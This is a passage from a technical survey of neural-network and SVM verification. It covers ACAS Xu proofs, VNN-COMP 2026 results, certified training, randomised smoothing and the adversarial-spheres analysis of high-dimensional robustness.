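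PyRAT needed less than three seconds per network for rule 1, which had taken Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours. PyRAT's slowest case, a proof of rule 2, took about 25 seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the gain, since all three winning tools ran on machines with graphics processors. But nnenum also settled 183 cases using only ordinary processors, although it got one other case wrong.

Vibecheck's two developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, by contrast, is a deliberately basic tool that attacks the network, tries bound propagation and never splits. It settled 92 of the 186 cases but did not prove rule 1 for any network. Bound propagation alone is therefore enough for many of the easier rules, but the harder ones need branch and bound.

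Reluplex could not prove or disprove rule 7 in 2017, but α,β-CROWN now finds a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. In some encounters, the network advises a strong turn even though the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds. For rule 8, Katz and colleagues found that the network disagreed with the original table, and they planned to have the network retrained.

Of the 47 counterexamples, 45 come from rules that do not suit the network concerned. Katz and colleagues decided that breaking rule 2 was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues also never applied rules 3 and 4 to the three networks that break them. Those networks handle encounters with no previous alert and at least a minute before the aircraft lose vertical separation, when giving no alert may well be right.

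The comparison also suggests an error in the 2017 results. Reluplex reported that rule 2 was false for 35 of 36 networks, but according to the 2026 results, the rule holds for two of those 36. Rounding may be the cause, since Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic and, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee soundness.

The size of the region greatly affects the running time. Katz and colleagues tested one network's local robustness around five input points. At the fifth, a proof took six seconds for an L∞ radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and about four hours for 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by placing two copies of the network side by side and requiring similar scores whenever the two inputs were close. This doubles the number of ReLU units and removes the restriction to a small region, and they succeeded only with small networks.

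Rules that compare two inputs have since become easier to check. The 2026 competition included 50 cases that tested ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity (roughly, that an output moves in one direction as an input increases), and four tools found a counterexample in every case.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each with three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause, and no known algorithm does this quickly for all formulas.

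To build the network, make each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and give each clause one hidden unit. The unit for "p or q or not r" is

ReLU(r − p − q)

If all the inputs are 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause units' outputs, so it equals 1 only when every clause is true.

A second output has to exclude values such as 0.5. One way is to add up

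x − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all the variables. Each term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can tell whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at 0 has therefore solved the formula. In the other direction, anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, which places the problem in the class NP.

Katz and colleagues' published version of this second part does not work. It requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, but that is true for every x between 0 and 1, so the requirement excludes none of these values. The theorem still holds because other constructions, such as the one above, work.

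The competition uses networks of this kind to test verifiers because their creator knows the right answers in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, which has one unit per clause and two per variable. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, so a problem that is NP-complete in general can be manageable in practice. The construction also shows that a shallow network can be as hard to verify, in the worst case, as a deep one. An SVM with a degree-2 kernel can be just as hard in the worst case.

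### Why five inputs make it feasible

The encoding needs a separate input for each logical variable. Five inputs therefore allow only 32 combinations of true and false, and a computer could try them all.

The number of inputs also limits how many patterns of on and off units can occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along one hyperplane. With five inputs, 300 hyperplanes divide the space into at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, although 300 units could in principle form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Arranging the 300 units in six layers of 50 raises the limit to about 10³⁸, because each layer can divide the regions left by the previous one. That is still a huge number, but bounds rule out most regions, many at a time. Reluplex proved rule 1 with an average of about 37,000 splits per network.

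Other competition results support this explanation. One benchmark contains networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and the three leading tools settled all 32 cases. But a proof can be hard even with few inputs. Another benchmark, on the stability of a flying robot's controller, has six inputs and a network of 275 parameters. Two tools settled all 80 cases, while PyRAT found eight counterexamples and proved none of the other cases.

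The difficulty of verifying a network also depends partly on how the network is written. Relusplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units that can switch within the region. The rewritten networks are harder to verify.

### Could an SVM have done the job?

A linear SVM would have been trivial to verify, but it could not have learned the right advice from these five inputs.

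The reason is that the set of inputs for which one linear score beats all the others is convex, meaning that if two points belong to it, so does every point between them. Consider a slower intruder directly behind the aircraft and flying the same way. The two are drawing apart, so "clear of conflict" is presumably the right answer. "Directly behind" can be written as either π or −π radians, and a linear classifier that answers "clear of conflict" for both must also do so for the midpoint, 0. At 0, the intruder is directly ahead and the aircraft is catching up with it, and rule 4 requires an alert.

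A Gaussian SVM can draw curved boundaries and would not have this problem, but memory could be an obstacle. Each ACAS Xu network stores about 13,000 numbers. A support vector needs ten, five for its inputs and five for its weights in the five scores, so an SVM of the same size could have about 1,300 support vectors. It is an open question whether that is enough to reproduce the table. Rule 1 also limits the value of a score, so the SVM would have to learn the table's scores as well as its choices.

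Proving the rules looks feasible. For example, the score of the Gaussian SVM with ‖w‖ = 5 and γ = 0.5 changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. If the five inputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each range is divided into 12 equal parts, the result is 12⁵ = 248,832 boxes. Every point is within 0.094 of its box's centre, so its score differs from the centre's by less than 0.5. A rule that requires a positive score throughout therefore holds if the score is above 0.5 at every centre, which a computer can check in seconds.

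If the score comes closer to zero somewhere, the verifier can split the boxes there again. It may never finish if the rule holds with zero margin, because splitting a curved function, unlike splitting a ReLU, does not make the formula exact. With 784 inputs, the same method would have to divide each input's range into 140 parts, producing more than 10¹⁶⁸⁰ boxes.

Yet nobody seems to have published a proof of a rule like these for an SVM. SAVer's proofs for images with a repainted frame come closest, but each concerns only one image. Nusser's SVMs for safety-related systems would be good candidates for such a proof. With two inputs, the calculation above needs only 64 boxes, and it would replace the expert's visual inspection with a proof.

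The networks' ReLU form allowed an exact method, but their small number of inputs did more to make these proofs possible. Researchers may have proved the rules for networks rather than SVMs simply because someone had built networks for an aircraft.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Ordinary aircraft software can already be certified by proof. Urban and Miné explain that the standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 made this possible in the 2010s, with an emphasis on sound methods. A proof about source code counts for the compiled program only if the compilation is also certified.

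Reluplex would not meet that standard because it uses rounded arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they do not guarantee this on graphics processors.

Rules for machine learning are newer. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a development standard for aircraft systems that use it. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace produced *ForMuLA*, a report on the use of formal methods for learned systems. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025.

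Collins also supplies a competition benchmark of networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. According to its description, checking that a trained network is correct and robust is a crucial step in showing that it has no unintended functions. Some of the rules have the same if-then form as those for ACAS Xu. Others require the estimate to stay stable, or to move in the right direction, when some of the readings change. The networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but only 2 to 16 of them vary under the stability rules. Seven tools settled all 62 cases, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17.

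Proving all ten rules for ACAS Xu would still not establish the most important property, that the aircraft avoids collisions. Each rule concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in response. Other researchers had already analysed the lookup-table version of a related system to find regions from which no collision can occur. Katz and colleagues suggest combining that analysis with their own to verify that an aircraft following the networks' advice avoids the intruder.

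## Image networks with thousands of inputs

The aircraft networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. A network that classifies colour photographs has three inputs per pixel and usually millions of parameters. The best evidence of how well verifiers handle such networks comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition that also produced the recent ACAS Xu results.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Kaulen and colleagues had ranked only seven a year earlier. Each test case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the rules allow a total of six hours for all the cases in a benchmark. The tools run on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns ten points, no answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150 points. A tool that reports that a property is false must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check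 by running the network on it. They have no such test for a claimed proof, and count it as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample.

α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, the basic tool that never splits a problem into cases, settled 1,551. These shares depend heavily on which cases people submit, and some contributors remove the easy ones beforehand. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks with thousands of inputs, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

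| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | False | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

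The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every case for the largest network but left more than a third open for the smallest ones, the vision transformers. This is partly because the transformer benchmark leaves out properties that a simple method could prove, and partly because attention layers make transformers hard to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but it gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so some of these proofs may be false. The competition was unlikely to expose a false proof, because the contributors had already removed most of the transformer cases with counterexamples.

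No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, partly because most of the properties were false. The networks' hidden units also output only +1 or −1, which suits cheap hardware but makes the network's output jump instead of changing gradually.

### The network with 138 million parameters

VGGNet-16 is a well-known network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Its 150,528 inputs are the three colour values of 224 × 224 pixels. Each property requires the label of a photograph to stay the same while a random selection of these values varies within fixed limits. The selections range from a single value to all 150,528. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

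The size of the network hardly matters when only one value can vary. The network is built from ReLU units and max-pooling units (which pass on the largest of several numbers), so its scores are piecewise linear. Along a line, the scores form straight segments that a verifier can check one by one. In one respect this problem is even easier than ACAS Xu, because only one input varies instead of five.

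The proof with all 150,528 values free is more impressive, but how much it guarantees depends on how far the values may move, and the benchmark's description does not give that distance. It is probably very small, because in a network this large even a modest change to every pixel could switch far too many ReLU units to split one by one in the twenty minutes available for an average case. If the box's sides are shorter than one brightness level, the original may be the only ordinary image file inside it, as happened with the linear SVM for images of this size.

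### Training a network to be provable

Ordinary training rewards correct labels, whether or not a verifier can bound the scores afterwards. Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the quantity being minimised. The bound usually comes from interval arithmetic because this takes little more computation than running the network twice. For each training image, the algorithm computes an interval for every score over the whole box around the image, then adjusts the weights to raise the lowest possible score of the correct class and reduce the highest possible scores of the others.

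A small example shows how this tightens the bounds. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the score is ten times the first output minus nine times the second. For positive x, the score is x. If x lies between 1 − r and 1 + r, the score varies by r in either direction, but interval arithmetic allows for 19r. A network with one hidden unit and an output weight of 1 computes the same score, and for it interval arithmetic gives exactly r. Training on the interval bound favours the second network, whereas ordinary training favours neither.

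Certified training lowers accuracy, because large weights that cancel each other are often useful and the training discourages them even where the cancellation is harmless. Newer methods therefore compromise between accuracy and ease of proof. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the loss on adversarial examples and the loss on the interval bounds. Konstantin Kaulen used it to train six convolutional networks for the 2026 competition, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Wide" marks a network with wider layers.

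| Data set | L∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

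Even networks trained for proof have no proof for many images. When each input value can change by up to 2/255, or two brightness levels, the standard CIFAR-10 network has a proof for about four in five of the images it labels correctly. At 8/255, the proportion falls to about three in five, and the network mislabels over 40% of the unchanged images. LipNeXt, the distance-limited network, has certificates at L2 radius 108/255, which cover L∞ changes of almost 2/255. At that size, it certifies fewer images than the standard network but labels more unchanged images correctly.

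The unsettled images make it hard to rank the networks. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network. But if all its unsettled images were robust, its true figure would be 74.6%, above the standard network's maximum of 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. Across all six networks, verification reached the time limit on 2,994 images, which took about 35 days of computing.

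For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 cases from these networks, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them and Vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, so the simplest bounds were not enough for these cases even after certified training.

### Keeping more of the products

Other researchers look for bounds that lie between the cheap and the expensive. A ReLU unit with input sum s and output z satisfies

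z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0

and no other value of z does. Because the last condition multiplies variables together, verifying a ReLU network becomes a quadratic problem, much like verifying an SVM with a degree-2 kernel. Awasthi and colleagues' relaxation for such SVMs, a form of semidefinite programming, also works for networks. It gives tight bounds but has to keep track of every pair of variables, which is more than 1.6 million entries for a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units. A linear relaxation of the separate units ignores the products and is much faster, but it loses the connections between units.

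*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the products that seem to matter most. It replaces each one with a new variable, whose square can be at most the product of the two variables that stand for the factors' squares. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method certifies more images than the linear relaxation and runs orders of magnitude faster than semidefinite programming. To save more time, the procedure treats each rival class separately. It tries a fast verifier on every class and uses a slower one only where the fast one fails. On a fully connected MNIST network, this procedure matched the certified accuracy of semidefinite programming in as little as a seventh of the time.

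### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, needs no bounds on the classifier's formula. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every input value. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, restate the standard guarantee. If a noisy copy of x gets the winning class with probability p, and p is above ½, the outcome of the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

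σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16.

To see why, consider all classifiers with the same p at x, and look for the one that loses the most votes when x moves by δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its share of the vote falls to

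Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which reaches ½ when the length of δ is σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier keeps at least as many votes.

For a linear SVM, the formula gives the exact safe distance. If x is at distance d from the hyperplane, a noisy copy stays on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ), and the formula returns d, the same radius as dividing the score by ‖w‖₂. For a Gaussian SVM or a deep network, the true distance may be larger than the formula's result. The method uses only the predicted labels, so an SVM's simpler decision function has no advantage except perhaps faster predictions.

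The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, which may label the unchanged image differently. It is also statistical, because p has to be estimated from noisy copies of the image. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 2.46σ. With 100,000 identically labelled copies, the limit rises only to 3.81σ. A larger σ increases the radius but also obscures the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

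Under L∞ distance, the guarantee shrinks as the number of inputs, n, grows, because an L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 1.16/√n. For pixel values from 0 to 1, this comes to

- 10.6 of 255 levels for an MNIST image (784 inputs)
- 5.4 levels for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 inputs)
- 0.76 of a level for an ImageNet photograph (150,528 inputs)

No calculation from the same votes can guarantee a larger L∞ radius than this. For a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, the true L2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), and the true L∞ radius is smaller by a factor of exactly √n. Any valid certificate based only on p and Gaussian noise must hold for this classifier too, so its L∞ radius cannot be larger. To guarantee 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, which is five times the whole range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything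 under so much noise.

Smoothing can still be useful for systems that are too large for other methods. Delattre and colleagues apply it to filters that judge a picture together with its text, including pairs that are harmful only in combination. Certifying the picture and the text separately does not protect the combination, because an attacker can change both, and both changes reduce the same lead in votes. Their theorem combines random changes to the words with Gaussian noise on the picture and gives one certificate for both.

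A filter can also raise the alarm with less than a majority of "unsafe" votes. If it does so whenever their share exceeds a threshold τ, the radius for changes to the picture alone becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, the radius is 1.80, compared with 1.16 for a majority vote. The lower threshold makes it harder for an attacker to suppress the alarm but is likely to cause more false alarms.

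### What a ball around a photograph leaves out

Engineers could write safety rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs measure the quantities used in the rules. For example, "an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead" is a range of distances and angles. An image network's inputs are pixel brightnesses, and nobody can write down the set of pixel values that make up all images of a pedestrian. Such a description would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the network would be unnecessary.

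Researchers take photographs that people have labelled and prove that the network gives the same label to every image in a small ball around each one, meaning every image whose pixels differ only slightly from the photograph's. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls these statements "properties" and not "specifications". This seems right, because a network could satisfy all of them and still be dangerous. A pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat, or the same pedestrian after a step to the left, produces an image far outside the ball. A car could compute a new proof for every camera frame, but if the network had mistaken the pedestrian for a shadow, the proof would only show that it makes the same mistake on nearly identical images.

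Some of the competition's benchmarks are meant to represent more realistic changes. One covers camera movements in a room, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. However, the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark also replaces the actual sequence of views with a separate range of values for each pixel, which allows many images that no camera position would produce.

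A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one benchmark, a generator turns five numbers into a picture of the road with a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance to the vehicle, and the other four vary the surroundings. The other network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. The combined network has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cases, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12.

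This is closer to a meaningful rule because it concerns vehicles at certain distances, not just pixels. But it covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include everything a real camera might record. The difficulty of describing the world therefore remains, but in building the generator instead of stating the property. Each case also limits the five numbers to small ranges.

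Verifying classifiers of sentences raises similar problems. The safeNLP benchmark tests small classifiers that recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The contributors rephrased each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points and asked whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that supplies its inputs.

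A proof can cover the full range of inputs when they are few and have a clear meaning. The cersyve benchmark tests whether safety properties of control systems hold in every state within fixed bounds. Its networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 cases, and half of the properties were true.

### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the competition are tiny by current standards. Their designers limited them to two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and the networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In 2026, the largest transformer with a published robustness certificate of this kind seems to be the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that the model's most likely next token (a word or part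 of a word) stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text.

The method uses zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points that several affine forms can produce when they share the same unknowns, so the method is closely related to SAVer's way of bounding an SVM. GPT-2 scores each of 50,257 tokens, and calculating how all these scores depend on the input would take too long. The method therefore calculates a zonotope for a limited number of tokens and uses a cruder Lipschitz bound for the rest.

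The certified changes are very small. The tested radii include 0.0005 and 0.001, and a region this small almost certainly contains no other text, because replacing even one word changes the numbers that represent the text by much more. Some of the certificates are also wrong. At one setting, an attack changed two predictions that the method had certified.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which also verifies language models with zonotopes, notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. Even then, size remains a serious obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models.

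Even with a faster verifier, someone must still specify which inputs a proof should cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a claim about every text up to a given length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible texts of eight tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and check its outputs may have to try them all. A verifier that uses the weights can cover many inputs with one bound, as the image verifiers do, but the set of texts must have a mathematical description. The paper suggests sets with a formal structure, such as regular languages, which are sets of texts that a simple search expression can match. A rule about everything a user might type has no such description until someone decides which patterns matter.

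## Two spheres in 500 dimensions: what can be proved by hand

Nobody can describe mathematically the set of all images that show a pedestrian, but researchers can invent a task whose inputs have an exact description. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; also known as *Adversarial Spheres*) uses two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier receives the coordinates of a random point on one of the spheres and must say which sphere it is on. Each point has 500 coordinates, almost two thirds as many as the pixels in an MNIST digit, but the task is simple enough that researchers can prove by hand that some classifiers never make a mistake.

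### No errors in 20 million tests

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points and tested it on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. It made no errors, so its true error rate is very probably below 1.5 in 10 million.

They then attacked the network by starting from a random point on the inner sphere and moving it in small steps that increase the network's loss. After each step the point is returned to the sphere, so the correct answer never changes. The nearest errors the attack found were on average only 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. For networks with fewer than 100 inputs, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, although this does not prove that there were none.

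### The condition for a perfect classifier

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a quadratic network, which has one hidden layer and squares each weighted sum instead of applying ReLU. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it assigns a point to the inner sphere when

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

where the zᵢ are the point's coordinates along the new axes. The αᵢ depend on the network's weights and are unrelated to the weights that SVM training gives to examples.

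On the inner sphere, the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of the αᵢ. Its maximum is the largest αᵢ, reached where the corresponding axis meets the sphere. The classifier is therefore right on the whole inner sphere exactly when every αᵢ is below 1. On the outer sphere, the squares add up to 1.69, so the minimum of the left side is 1.69 times the smallest αᵢ. The classifier is right there exactly when every αᵢ is above 1/1.69, or about 0.59. It therefore makes no errors on either sphere exactly when all 500 αᵢ lie between these two bounds.

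The same numbers give a certified radius, because every point on the boundary is between 1/√α_max and 1/√α_min from the centre. If every αᵢ lies between 0.7 and 0.8, every point on the inner sphere is at least 0.118 from the boundary and every point on the outer sphere is at least 0.104 from it. If every αᵢ equals 0.756, the boundary is a sphere of radius 1.15 and both distances are 0.15, which is the best possible.

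An SVM with the kernel (x·y)² has a boundary of the same form. Multiplying out its squares gives a score x·Ax − b, where A is a symmetric 500 × 500 matrix. Rotating the axes to match A's eigenvectors turns x·Ax into a weighted sum of squares. If b is positive and low scores mean the inner sphere, the αᵢ are the eigenvalues of A divided by b. The proof therefore covers both classifiers, and a computer can find all 500 eigenvalues in a fraction of a second. The more general kernel (x·y + c)² adds a linear term that can move the ellipsoid off centre. The simple condition no longer applies in that case, but a computer can still find the extreme scores on each sphere exactly.

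Each SAVer proof concerns a single image, whereas the condition on the αᵢ covers every input that can occur in the task. The condition can do this because both the formula and the definition of a sphere are built from squares.

A ReLU network has to approximate the round boundary with flat pieces. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that a ReLU network robust on two concentric spheres needs a number of linear regions that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In a perfect network, each flat piece of the boundary must fit between radii 1 and 1.3, so, seen from the centre, it lies within 40 degrees of some axis. In 500 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10⁹⁸ is that close to a given axis, so the boundary needs more than 10⁹⁸ pieces. This bound does not rule out a perfect ReLU network, since 1,000 units in one layer can create about 10³⁰⁰ regions, but nobody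 could check the pieces one by one.

### How a wrong classifier passes the test

With a fresh supply of training points at every step, the quadratic network learned a perfect solution. With only a million training points, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of its 500 αᵢ were outside the permitted range. (A figure caption in the paper gives 394, perhaps from a different training run.)

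Suppose half of the αᵢ are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, so that all 500 are wrong. About half of a random point's squared length lies in each group of coordinates, so the left side of the condition is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the classifier labels both correctly. The chance that a random point is unbalanced enough to cause an error is below 10⁻³³, but a typical point on the inner sphere is only 0.36 away from a misclassified point.

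Gilmer and colleagues use a normal approximation to estimate their flawed network's error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. The same approximation gives 10⁻¹⁸ for the example with 0.5 and 1.1, though such estimates are rough.

Training can make a perfect classifier worse. Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with every αᵢ in the permitted range, and errors appeared within 1,000 steps of training. The average loss kept falling while the worst loss rose.

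### Why the errors are so close

Concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces, explains this. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/500 and a typical coordinate is about 0.045 in size. This holds for any choice of axes, so whichever point we call the north pole, almost the whole sphere lies close to the equator.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere, and all the errors form a single cap around the north pole. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, such a cap ends at a latitude of about 78 degrees, and a point on the equator is 1.27 from its edge. In 500 dimensions, the cap extends down to a latitude of 6 degrees, and a point on the equator is only 0.104 from its edge.

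No other arrangement of the errors does better. By an isoperimetric inequality, a cap has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere among all sets of the same size. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that if any classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where n is the number of inputs and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from the formula for randomised smoothing. At a fixed error rate, the distance therefore shrinks like 1/√n. Doubling the distance from 0.104 to 0.208 would require reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Even at 1 in 10 million, the limit is only 0.23.

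The theorem applies to SVMs as well as networks because its proof uses only the size of the error set. Gilmer and colleagues tested 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, against the theorem's bound. The networks' average distances to the nearest error were all close to the maximum the theorem allows. The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, such as a quadratic one whose αᵢ are all in range.

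### Limits for linear and quadratic classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derive limits that depend on the form of the classifier. For a linear classifier with no errors and two equally common classes, the average distance to the boundary is at most

½‖m₁ − m₂‖

where m₁ and m₂ are the average inputs of the two classes. The proof takes one line. The average distance is half the difference between the classes' average scores, divided by ‖w‖, and the average scores differ by w·(m₁ − m₂). With errors, the limit rises in proportion to the error rate.

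For quadratic classifiers with scores of the form x·Ax, the limit depends instead on how much the average products of pairs of input coordinates differ between the classes. This limit is usually much higher. On the two spheres, both classes have an average input of zero, so no linear classifier can be accurate, but the average squares of their coordinates differ.

An example with images of 2 × 2 pixels shows the difference. Images in one class contain a vertical line and have a small amount a added to every pixel. Images in the other contain a horizontal line and have a subtracted from every pixel. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, but a change of length 2a is enough to fool it. With the pixels numbered down the columns, the quadratic score (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones. To change its sign, an attacker has to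 close the gap of 1 between x₁ and x₄ or between x₂ and x₃, which takes a change of length about 0.71 however small a is.

Fawzi and colleagues also attacked trained SVMs on two tasks, telling the digit 4 from 5 and aeroplanes from cars. They scaled every image to length 1. The distances are averages over the training images, and because they come from attacks, the true ones may be smaller.

| SVM | Test error, digits | Distance, digits | Test error, photographs | Distance, photographs |
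|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. Fawzi and colleagues argue that classifiers are fragile when they are not flexible enough for the task. The results for the digits support this, but on the photographs the more flexible SVMs were hardly more robust than the linear one. The theoretical limit for quadratic classifiers on the photographs is 0.87, which is too high to explain a measured distance of 0.03.

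Random noise is far less harmful than an attack of the same length. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, in n dimensions, a linear classifier tolerates random changes on the order of √n times as long as the smallest change that fools it, because only about 1/√n of a random change points towards the boundary. On the digits, the linear SVM tolerated random changes of length 0.97.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

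Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extend the argument from errors to labels. Suppose that inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, as pixel values do, and that the classifier gives some class at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class, where a class spread evenly over the cube has U = 1. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of a different label with probability at least

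1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

The published theorem mistakenly has 2π in the exponent; *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% for any number of inputs, even though the diagonal of a unit cube in 784 dimensions is 28.

This applies even to perfect classifiers, but the different label may be correct. If the two classes together fill the cube, most inputs are close to the true border, and the label should change when an input crosses it.

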